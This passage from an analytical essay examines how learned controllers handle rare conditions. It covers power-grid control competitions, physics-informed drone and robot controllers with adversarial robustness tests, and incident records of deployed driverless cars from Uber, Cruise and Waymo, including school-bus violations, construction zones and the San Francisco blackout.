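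Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to avoid the cost of simulating thousands of actions. They trained a network on simulator results to predict $\hat R(a)$, the highest line loading after an action $a$, and gave each action a prior weight

$$p(a) \propto e^{-\hat R(a)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the prediction counts. With $\tau = 0.1$, an action that should bring the highest loading to 0.9 gets about seven times the weight of one that should leave it at 1.1. The controller keeps the 512 best of more than 73,000 actions on the large grid, and a learned policy chooses among them with the same weights added to its own preferences.

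On a 118-substation grid with an opponent, this controller survived an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, compared with 113 for the same kind of policy without the prior. A switching-only version of the La Javaness controller, a heavily engineered descendant of a winning 2023 entry, survived 718 steps but took two and a half times as long per decision. The exact differences mean little because the test had only five scenarios and the new controller could take just one switching action at a time, but its gain over the policy without the prior is large enough to take seriously.

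The prior is only indirectly "physics-based", because a network learned it from simulated physics. In a state unlike those in its training data, the network's prediction can be wrong where a fresh simulation would be right. None of the controllers in this test could use redispatch or storage, which may explain much of the gap between their results and the rollout controller's.

### From the simulator to the control room

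Simulating an action before taking it works so well in these contests partly because the controller's simulator uses the same physics and protection rules as the grid it controls. PDM-Closed had a similar advantage in nuPlan. A real operator's model has wrong parameters and missing measurements, and the rollout controller would need a separate program to estimate the grid's state before it could simulate anything. The experiment by Tjhay and colleagues shows how much can go wrong in that estimation.

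The contests also simplify the emergencies. Grid2Op calculates a steady flow every five minutes, so it leaves out the swings in frequency and voltage that can bring down a grid within seconds. The opponents cut only selected lines, whereas the N-1 principle covers every line and power station. Real transmission grids have thousands of connection points. The actions in the 2026 contest also exclude load shedding, an emergency measure in which operators disconnect some customers to save the rest.

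The competitions' largest omission is the human dispatcher. In the practice that Tjhay and colleagues describe, a dispatcher watches the grid and tries to anticipate trouble a few hours ahead. An AI assistant recommends an action and gives its predicted effect and its confidence. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation or look for another action. A competition controller acts at once without approval, so its score doesn't measure whether a dispatcher would understand a strange-looking switching action in time to approve it, or would catch a bad one. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, AI4REALNET plans for full human control, people and AI learning together, and full control by AI. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes part of the project's work as moving a grid assistant from simulation to real operation and having it alert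 the operator when its data are too poor for it to act alone.

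## Trials on physical robots and aircraft

Controllers in the grid competitions could try each action on a simulator with the same physics as the grid. Nobody has such a simulator for a real drone, because the airflow around its rotors is too complicated to calculate in flight. But its designers know the drone's mass, the force of gravity and roughly how much thrust each motor gives. Several groups have kept this known physics and trained a network to learn only what it leaves out.

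### A known model plus a learned remainder

A residual dynamics model has the form

$$x_{k+1} = f_{\text{known}}(x_k, u_k) + \hat g(x_k, u_k)$$

where $f_{\text{known}}$ comes from physics and the network $\hat g$ predicts the remainder. To get training data, engineers subtract the motion that the physics predicts from the motion they recorded.

Limiting the size of $\hat g$ limits the harm a bad extrapolation can do. Suppose a drone's feedback controller pushes back with 20 newtons for every metre the drone is out of position. A steady wind force of 2 newtons then displaces it by 10 centimetres. A learned correction of up to 3 newtons could remove this error. In unfamiliar conditions, the correction might instead push with its full 3 newtons in the wind's direction, and the drone would settle 25 centimetres out of position. An unlimited network might push with 40 newtons in that direction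 and move the drone more than 2 metres. However, the limited network can cancel only half of a 6-newton wind force. This reasoning depends on the feedback controller being stable by itself and the motors having thrust to spare.

A residual policy corrects the action of a hand-designed controller instead of the model's prediction:

$$u = u_{\text{hand}}(x) + \pi_\theta(x), \qquad |\pi_\theta(x)| \le c$$

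The same reasoning about limits applies, but engineers can compare a predicted force with the measured acceleration during flight, and they have no such direct check for a correction to the action. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) reports that a bounded correction to the action reduced the steady error in wind by about 49% in simulation, both inside and outside its training range, though only one test wind was outside that range.

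Physics-informed losses are weaker than either design. They penalize the network during training for breaking a known physical equation, such as force equals mass times acceleration. Nothing enforces the equation after training, so the network may obey it closely at the states where the designers applied the penalty and break it elsewhere.

### Neural Lander

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift because its rotors push air against the surface. This ground effect makes it hard to land precisely. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, trained a network to predict the missing force $f_a$ in

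$$m\dot v = mg + f_u + f_a$$

where $m$ is the drone's mass, $v$ its velocity, $g$ gravity and $f_u$ the thrust that a simple motor model predicts. The network's inputs are height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. Its training data came from a single flight of about six minutes by an expert pilot. The controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it would otherwise command.

The missing force depends on the motor command, but the controller has to predict that force before it can choose the command. It therefore bases the prediction on the previous command. If a small change in the command causes a large change in the prediction, successive commands can move further apart instead of settling.

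Spectral normalization prevents this. After each training step, it rescales the weights of every layer so that the network's output can change by at most $\gamma$ times any change in its input. If $\gamma$ is small enough, each repetition shrinks the difference between successive commands. When the factor is 0.5, for instance, only 3% of the difference remains after five repetitions. With some further assumptions, Shi and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially to at most

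$$\frac{\epsilon_m}{\lambda_\Lambda(\lambda_K - L_a\rho)}$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in the predicted force, $\lambda_\Lambda$ and $\lambda_K$ measure the strength of the feedback, $L_a$ is the network's slope limit, and $\rho$ limits how fast the commands change.

The theorem takes $\epsilon_m$ as given, which is its main weakness for rare conditions. The slope limit helps a little. Suppose the network is accurate to 0.1 newtons at a descent speed of 1 metre per second, the fastest in its data, and neither the true force nor the prediction changes by more than 1 newton for each additional metre per second. At 2 metres per second, the error is then at most $0.1 + (1+1)\times 1 = 2.1$ newtons. But this bound depends on knowing how fast the true force can change, and the data can't establish that for speeds nobody flew.

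In ten recorded take-offs and landings, the drone reached the ground smoothly. Without the learned force, its final height was off by about 13 centimetres. Shi and colleagues report that a version without spectral normalization could produce unexpected commands that led to a crash. In another test, the drone flew low across a table edge, where the ground effect suddenly disappears, and the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. However, the researchers had first trained a new network on new data collected near that table, so this difficult condition was not unseen.

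### Neural-Fly in stronger winds than it trained on

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, tested a similar design in winds that were absent from its training. They split the missing force into two parts:

$$f(x, w) \approx \phi(x)\,a(w)$$

The network $\phi$ describes how the force depends on the drone's state $x$. The coefficients $a$ depend on the wind $w$, and the controller adjusts them in flight. The training data were 12 minutes of flight in six constant winds of up to 6.1 metres per second.

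A drone leans into the wind, so the network $\phi$ could have learned a shortcut by recognising each training wind from the drone's tilt and memorising the matching force. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from $\phi$'s output, and trained $\phi$ to make that prediction difficult.

During flight, the coefficients follow

$$\dot{\hat a} = -\lambda \hat a \;-\; P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a - y) \;+\; P\phi^\top s$$

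where $y$ is the measured leftover force and $s$ combines the errors in position and velocity. The first term pulls the coefficients gently back towards zero, the second corrects errors in the predicted force, and the third responds when the drone strays from its path. $P$, $R$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each response. O'Connell and colleagues proved that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a limit that depends on the network's remaining error, the measurement noise, and the size and rate of change of the coefficients. The proof needs no persistent excitation, so the drone doesn't have to wobble on purpose to learn about the wind.

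In a wind tunnel made of 1,296 fans, a 2.6-kilogram drone flew figures of eight. The baselines use the same feedback structure but estimate the leftover force differently. The simplest adds up past position errors. INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) and $\mathcal{L}_1$ adaptive control estimate the force directly from recent motion, which causes a slight lag. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres:

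| Wind (m/s) | Summed errors | $\mathcal{L}_1$ | INDI | Neural-Fly's adaptation without a network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including the three beyond its training range. Its error was 37% lower than INDI's at 4.2 metres per second and 35% lower at 8.5, but only 14% lower at 12.1, about twice the strongest training wind. Even in that wind, removing the network raised the error from 8.7 to 11.2 centimetres. The advantage over INDI may have shrunk because the drone tilts further in stronger wind, which also takes the network's inputs outside their training range. A network trained on a different, smaller drone did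 almost as well, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind.

Each figure comes from six laps of about six seconds. INDI was also at a disadvantage because the position controllers ran at 50 updates a second without sensors that measure motor speed, while an earlier INDI implementation relied on those sensors and 500 updates a second. The comparison is therefore fair for ordinary drones, but it doesn't establish that INDI performs worse on the hardware that suits it best.

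### A belt drive with more and less physics

The value of built-in physics is easier to isolate when engineers try several designs on one machine. Blanken and Gruijthuijsen, in *Machine Learning for Industrial Motion Control* (2024), did this at the Dutch company Sioux Technologies. Their machine moves a carriage with a cheap drive belt, as some 3D printers do. In the first design, the commanded force follows from the planned position $r$:

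$$u = \theta_a \ddot r + \theta_v \dot r + \theta_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot r)$$

The three terms account for the carriage's mass, friction that grows with speed, and constant friction. Only the three numbers $\theta$ come from data. Over ten runs, with about ten seconds of measurements in total, the typical error fell from 0.91 to 0.038 millimetres. Each update used an approximate model of the machine, which kept the learning stable.

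The remaining error repeated with every turn of the drive pulley. In the second design, Blanken and Gruijthuijsen therefore let $\theta_v$ vary with the pulley's angle, but required it to vary smoothly and repeat after each full turn. This reduced the error to 22 micrometres, again within a few runs.

The third design, a residual policy, supplements the first controller with a neural network that has no built-in information about the belt. The network's output is limited to 5 newtons in either direction. In a detailed simulator, this design greatly reduced the error, but it needed more than 6,000 trials, produced erratic commands, and abruptly got worse after about 7,000 trials. Blanken and Gruijthuijsen did not run it on the machine. Their results support using physical structure to learn quickly and safely, but they don't show which design would cope best with a rare condition, because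 the tests repeated the same ordinary movement without stretching the belt or putting an unusual load on the carriage.

A drone experiment also suggests that a more restricted residual needn't be less accurate. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), a controller whose residual had a physics-based form tracked as accurately as a predictive controller with an unrestricted network, and needed one twentieth of the computation on the same hardware.

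### Adversarial attacks on a walking robot

Unlike the wind that pushes on a drone, the disturbances in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* were chosen to cause failure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for those most likely to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall. They mainly tested a learned controller that had rarely failed in the field and that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

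The adversary is a network trained by reinforcement learning. Every 0.02 seconds it can change the walking command, the robot's estimate of its orientation, and the forces on its feet. It loses a point for every step the robot stays up and gains smaller rewards when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors. A simpler adversary, rewarded for lowering the controller's reward, made the robot walk badly but never made it fall.

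The limits on the attack came from field experience:

| What the adversary changes | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, in each direction | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s |
| Error in estimated orientation | 3° |
| Force on a foot, along each axis | 15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, and a penalty on the adversary's weights kept the attack smooth. An error of three degrees is realistic, because motion-capture cameras recorded errors almost that large while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. Within these limits, no single kind of attack made the robot fall, but any two kinds combined did.

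Random variation in training (domain randomization) did not protect the robots. A simpler controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons could withstand stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned sequence of pushes within the same range still knocked it over. This is probably because random pushes rarely come in the right directions at the right times. If a fall takes ten pushes in a row, each in a specific one of four directions, random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the controller may never encounter it in training.

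Random tests miss such weaknesses too. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials with a basic controller, although an adversary could make the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics who tried to make the simulated robot fall, only three succeeded within five minutes.

On the physical robot, the researchers attacked only the commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces precisely. The original controller lost its balance on flat ground with orientation errors of up to 3°, but withstood the attack when the limit was 2°. Both results matched the simulation. To prevent damage, the researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the ground.

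They then retrained the controller, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of cases. New adversaries trained against this version failed to topple it in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The retrained robot also stayed upright on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. This is encouraging because neither surface was part of the attack. Adversarial training can reduce ordinary performance, but the robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

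Shi, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs they did with the whiteboard and mattress, and they did not attack the robot's measurements of the terrain ahead. They also don't guarantee that their search finds every weakness. In a simpler simulated test, a controller retrained against pushes from one side still fell when a new adversary pushed from the other. The same method also toppled a simulated robot whose controller plans with a physical model, so such weaknesses aren't limited to learned controllers.

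### Unfamiliar and damaged machines

Some recent controllers handle unseen conditions by identifying the machine's dynamics while running it. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 separate policies for 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one small network with memory and 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. They used domain knowledge to choose simulated quadrotors that cover realistic masses, sizes, motor delays and thrusts.

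Without retraining, this network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. Nine were new to it but within the range of the simulated machines. The tenth had a flexible frame, which none of the simulated machines had. The network also flew with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although every simulated machine had four matching ones. Outdoors, it remained stable in gusts of up to 10 metres per second.

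In one comparison, this flexibility made tracking only slightly less accurate. On a quadrotor called Crazyflie, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained specifically for that machine. Eschmann and colleagues could accurately estimate a machine's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory, which suggests that the network infers the properties of the machine it is controlling. This fits the theoretical result that a policy with memory can control systems that no fixed rule can. The network's adaptation has limits, though. A simulated quadrotor with a ratio of 12, far above the training maximum of 5, stayed under control but flew at noticeably wrong heights.

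In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) applied a similar idea to legged and wheeled robots, using a controller with a memory of many seconds. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two to three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven to eight seconds before walking on what was left. Neither kind of damage was part of its training. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed. One robot, walking on two legs without ankle motors, fell at first and walked stably only on its third attempt. Learning through such failures would be unsafe in a car with passengers.

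*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) continually updates a learned correction to a simple drone model, known as residual dynamics, and retrains the policy every five seconds in a simulator that uses the corrected model. In simulated hovering with a disturbance outside the baselines' usual conditions, its average error was 10.5 centimetres, compared with 23.1 for DATT, a learned policy trained only on disturbances half as strong, and 55.2 for an adaptive predictive controller.

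Pan and colleagues increased a small drone's mass by 37% and pointed a fan at it. The policy compensated after two or three updates, which took roughly 10 to 15 seconds. They report no baseline for this flight, and a powerful computer on the ground did the training. The delay also restricts the method to conditions that last. It could help a drone carrying an extra load, but the first update would come too late for a car that has just reached an icy bend. The method penalizes steep changes in the learned correction during training but, unlike Neural Lander, doesn't impose a hard limit on them.

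### Small numbers and protected test sites

Physical trials can reveal errors in a simulator that more runs of the same simulator would not expose. Eschmann and colleagues found that delays in the drones' software and measurements mattered more than errors in the flight model. Some drones bobbed up and down, and the researchers could reproduce this in simulation only after they delayed the velocity measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds.

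Trials usually include too few runs to estimate a failure rate. Even if all ten of Neural Lander's recorded flights count as successes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 26%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Large improvements in average accuracy can still be convincing with so few runs, because every second of flight adds information about tracking error, while a whole flight adds at most one crash.

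Comparisons are also harder to control in physical trials than in a simulator. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) compares three controllers under identical replayed physics. This is impossible outdoors because no two flights encounter the same gust. Neural-Fly's wind tunnel is a good compromise, but its winds were mostly steady and uniform. The wind in the outdoor test stayed below 5 metres per second, so all the evidence for Neural-Fly beyond its training range comes from the tunnel.

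Many of these drones relied on motion-capture cameras for their position, which a delivery drone wouldn't have. Researchers also have to protect their machines and themselves, so the most dangerous combinations of conditions got the least testing. Eschmann and colleagues did not push their larger quadrotors to the limit, to avoid crashes. The attacks on the real ANYmal were on flat ground, although the simulated adversary had learned to use stairs to make the robot fall.

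## Records from deployed driverless cars

Driverless taxis on public roads can meet the most dangerous combinations of conditions, which experimenters can exclude from a trial. The taxis encounter school buses, roadworks and power cuts, and US regulators publish some records of what happens. Because these cars combine learned networks with hand-written rules, maps and remote human helpers, the records are evidence about the whole hybrid controller. They seldom show whether a learned network, a written rule or another part was to blame for a failure.

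### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

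In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report, the software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but here the car should have stayed still. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, left out the dragging, and the company later paid a penalty for the omission.

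### School buses

In both of those cases, designers had failed to anticipate a situation. In the school-bus case, by contrast, Waymo's engineers knew the rule in advance. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The case therefore tests whether a company can make its cars follow a known rule reliably when the scene varies.

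On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

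Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to clear the way when it should have kept waiting. The report does not identify which of these parts were learned.

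Waymo's recall over illegal school bus passing covered 3,067 vehicles. The company had already sent out new software between 5 and 17 November that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of the way. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

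The Austin school district kept reporting violations and had documented 19 by 20 November, when it wrote to ask Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Some of these happened before the update had reached the whole fleet, so they are weaker evidence against it than the later ones. CBS News reported a 20th citation as of 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January. The district then repeated its request.

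The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents in detail. On 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an undivided road in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

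This failure differs from the one Waymo described in the recall. The car stopped correctly and apparently queried the assistant because its software was uncertain about the signals. A shield enforcing the rule "stay stopped until the signals are off" would have prevented the September fault if the car had recognised the signals. But a written rule is only as reliable as the method used to decide whether it applies, so in January a shield that accepted the assistant's answer would have let the car go.

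### The query of November 2026

NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was supposedly complete. In the query, the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

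Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". According to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), the company also told reporters that it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November 2025, and 30 in the roughly 35 school weeks between then and the query. Then 60% of the incidents came after the remedy, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to about 0.9. With different totals, most incidents could also have come after a remedy that did nothing. The public can't tell which is true,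 because NHTSA marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo's reply is hard to assess for a similar reason. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to see the violation. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film cars passing its stop arm. If a bus has no such cameras, a car could pass it illegally without being cited.

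Even a lower rate would not fully answer the criticism, because passing a stopped school bus has no benefit that could justify an occasional error, and the car can easily wait instead. The incidents that followed the remedy, after a year of attention from the company and two federal agencies, are good evidence that adding an explicit rule does not guarantee that the car will apply it.

### Closed ramps, construction zones and a flooded road

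On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

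Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The report attributes the behaviour to giving other freeway hazards too much weight "and/or" not recognising the construction zone, so it is unclear whether the cars failed to detect the zones or detected them and chose the wrong action. Better detection alone might not be enough, since the simulated planners that received exact positions also failed in work zones.

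The remedy reached all driverless vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The new software is meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that still enter a zone. The May events are some evidence that the April measures fell short, although cones across a lane are a different problem from a closed ramp. The recall report, filed on 2 July, contains no later test of the June software, so it provides little evidence about whether the problem is solved.

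What went wrong is clearer in a case from 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. It detected the hazard but responded wrongly, as PlanT did at the blocked roads in CARLA.

As an interim remedy for its 3,791 vehicles, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. Restricting where a car drives uses domain knowledge without requiring the car to handle the rare case, but it works only for conditions that someone can predict. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, but there is no similar warning of a fire in an electrical substation.

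### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in junctions.

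*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Even if every stoppage happened at a different crossing, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings had none, so a test of single crossings might have looked fairly good. But the county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand and at least three that hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

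Remote assistance failed in San Francisco because too many cars needed an answer at once, whereas beside the school bus in Austin one person gave a wrong answer. Suppose 600 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes, or 200 crossings a minute, and ten assistants can together answer 20 questions a minute. If 5% of crossings lead to a question, the assistants receive ten a minute and keep up. If 15% do, they receive 30 a minute and the queue grows. After 15 minutes, more than 100 cars are waiting, and a car with a new question waits more than five minutes for an answer.

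This kind of failure doesn't show up when engineers test one car at a time. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a power cut puts the whole fleet into the same rare condition at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

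The other fallback is a safe stop. Waymo's cars belong to the class of automated vehicles that must handle their own failures and stop safely without a driver. Predictive safety filters also rely on a safe final state. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is and who else needs the road. A car that stops in the middle of a dark junction avoids causing a high-speed crash, but it may block a fire engine. Cruise's car had the opposite problem because it moved when it should have stayed still.

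Waymo suspended its service that evening and directed its cars to park. It announced a fleet-wide software update to let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders, according to Smart Cities Dive. If cars ask for human confirmation less often, the queue of requests gets shorter, but this also removes a human check that may be most needed during a large outage.

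Only another widespread outage, or a realistic staged one, would properly test the update. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman argues that regulators should go further and, after a mishandled blackout, require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, since an earthquake could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and overload phone networks all at once.

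### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record looks much better than these cases might suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim, made when it announced the school-bus recall, that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. A published study with confidence intervals is more useful, because a ratio alone doesn't show how many crashes or miles it is based on.

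Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with another vehicle at a junction, any injury reported | 96% | 87% to 99% |
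| Collision with another vehicle at a junction, airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

They found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse. The interval for serious injuries is wide because such crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a considerable improvement. Only a large bias could explain away results of this size.

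The comparison has several limitations. The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage, although the crashes come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so their true crash rate has to be estimated. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a low standard for a machine, though a fair one for judging the effect on public safety. The 56.7 million miles are also far too few to compare death rates, which Kalra and Paddock calculated would take 275 million miles without a death.

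The study covers driving up to January 2025, before the school-bus fault appeared, the power cut happened, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its 56.7 million miles include driving by many versions of the software. The faulty release of August 2025 shows that a later version can be worse in a particular scene, so a good record from one period may not hold for the next.

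### A good average with repeated failures

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly pass stopped school buses illegally. Suppose its cars drive two million miles a week and meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, or 200 times a week. If they wrongly pass 1% of those buses, they commit two violations a week, enough to alarm a school district. If one wrong pass in a thousand injures a child, the fleet causes an average of one such injury every 500 weeks, or every billion miles.

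In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers cause about 770 injuries over the same distance. A fleet that is 80% safer overall would cause 154, and the school-bus fault would raise that to 155. No study of crash rates could detect the difference. If the fault became ten times worse, the fleet would still be almost 80% safer than human drivers.

Crash rates also leave out failures that cause no crash. Thirteen cars entered construction zones in April and May 2026, and a car held up an ambulance in December. Such events count only if they lead to a reportable crash, even if delaying an ambulance harms a patient.

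On present evidence, the average indicates that replacing human drivers with this fleet would probably reduce injuries under the conditions studied, but it does not show whether the cars obey a particular rule or cope with a particular condition. Parents in Austin have good reason to care about that even if the average is reassuring, and engineers need to know it to decide what to fix.

### What goes uncounted

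Records of real driving capture unusual combinations of circumstances and their consequences. A benchmark designer would probably not have combined a substation fire, a shared pool of remote assistants and an ambulance, for example. But the records are weak as measurements because they depend on who was watching and what companies had to disclose.

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged that city records can't fully show how driverless cars affected the emergency response. At a conference in January 2026, Waymo did not tell the state regulator how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The figure, nearly 1,600 stoppages, became widely known only later. Even a report required by law can omit the most important fact, as Cruise's did when it left out the dragging.

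Counts of the same events can differ too. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by November 2025, Waymo connected 12 citations to its software fault, and NHTSA's summary of the later query lists eight citations from the district. Violations, citations and incidents with a known cause are different things, and counts of them are not rates.

Calculating a violation rate requires a count of how often the cars met the condition. For example, 19 violations would be a rate of about 1% if Waymo's cars met 2,000 stopped school buses in Austin in the autumn of 2025, but about 0.1% if they met 20,000. Waymo could probably estimate this count from its logs, along with those for closed ramps and dark signals. Publishing the counts and the number of violations by month and software version would show whether each remedy worked, without revealing anything about how the software is built.
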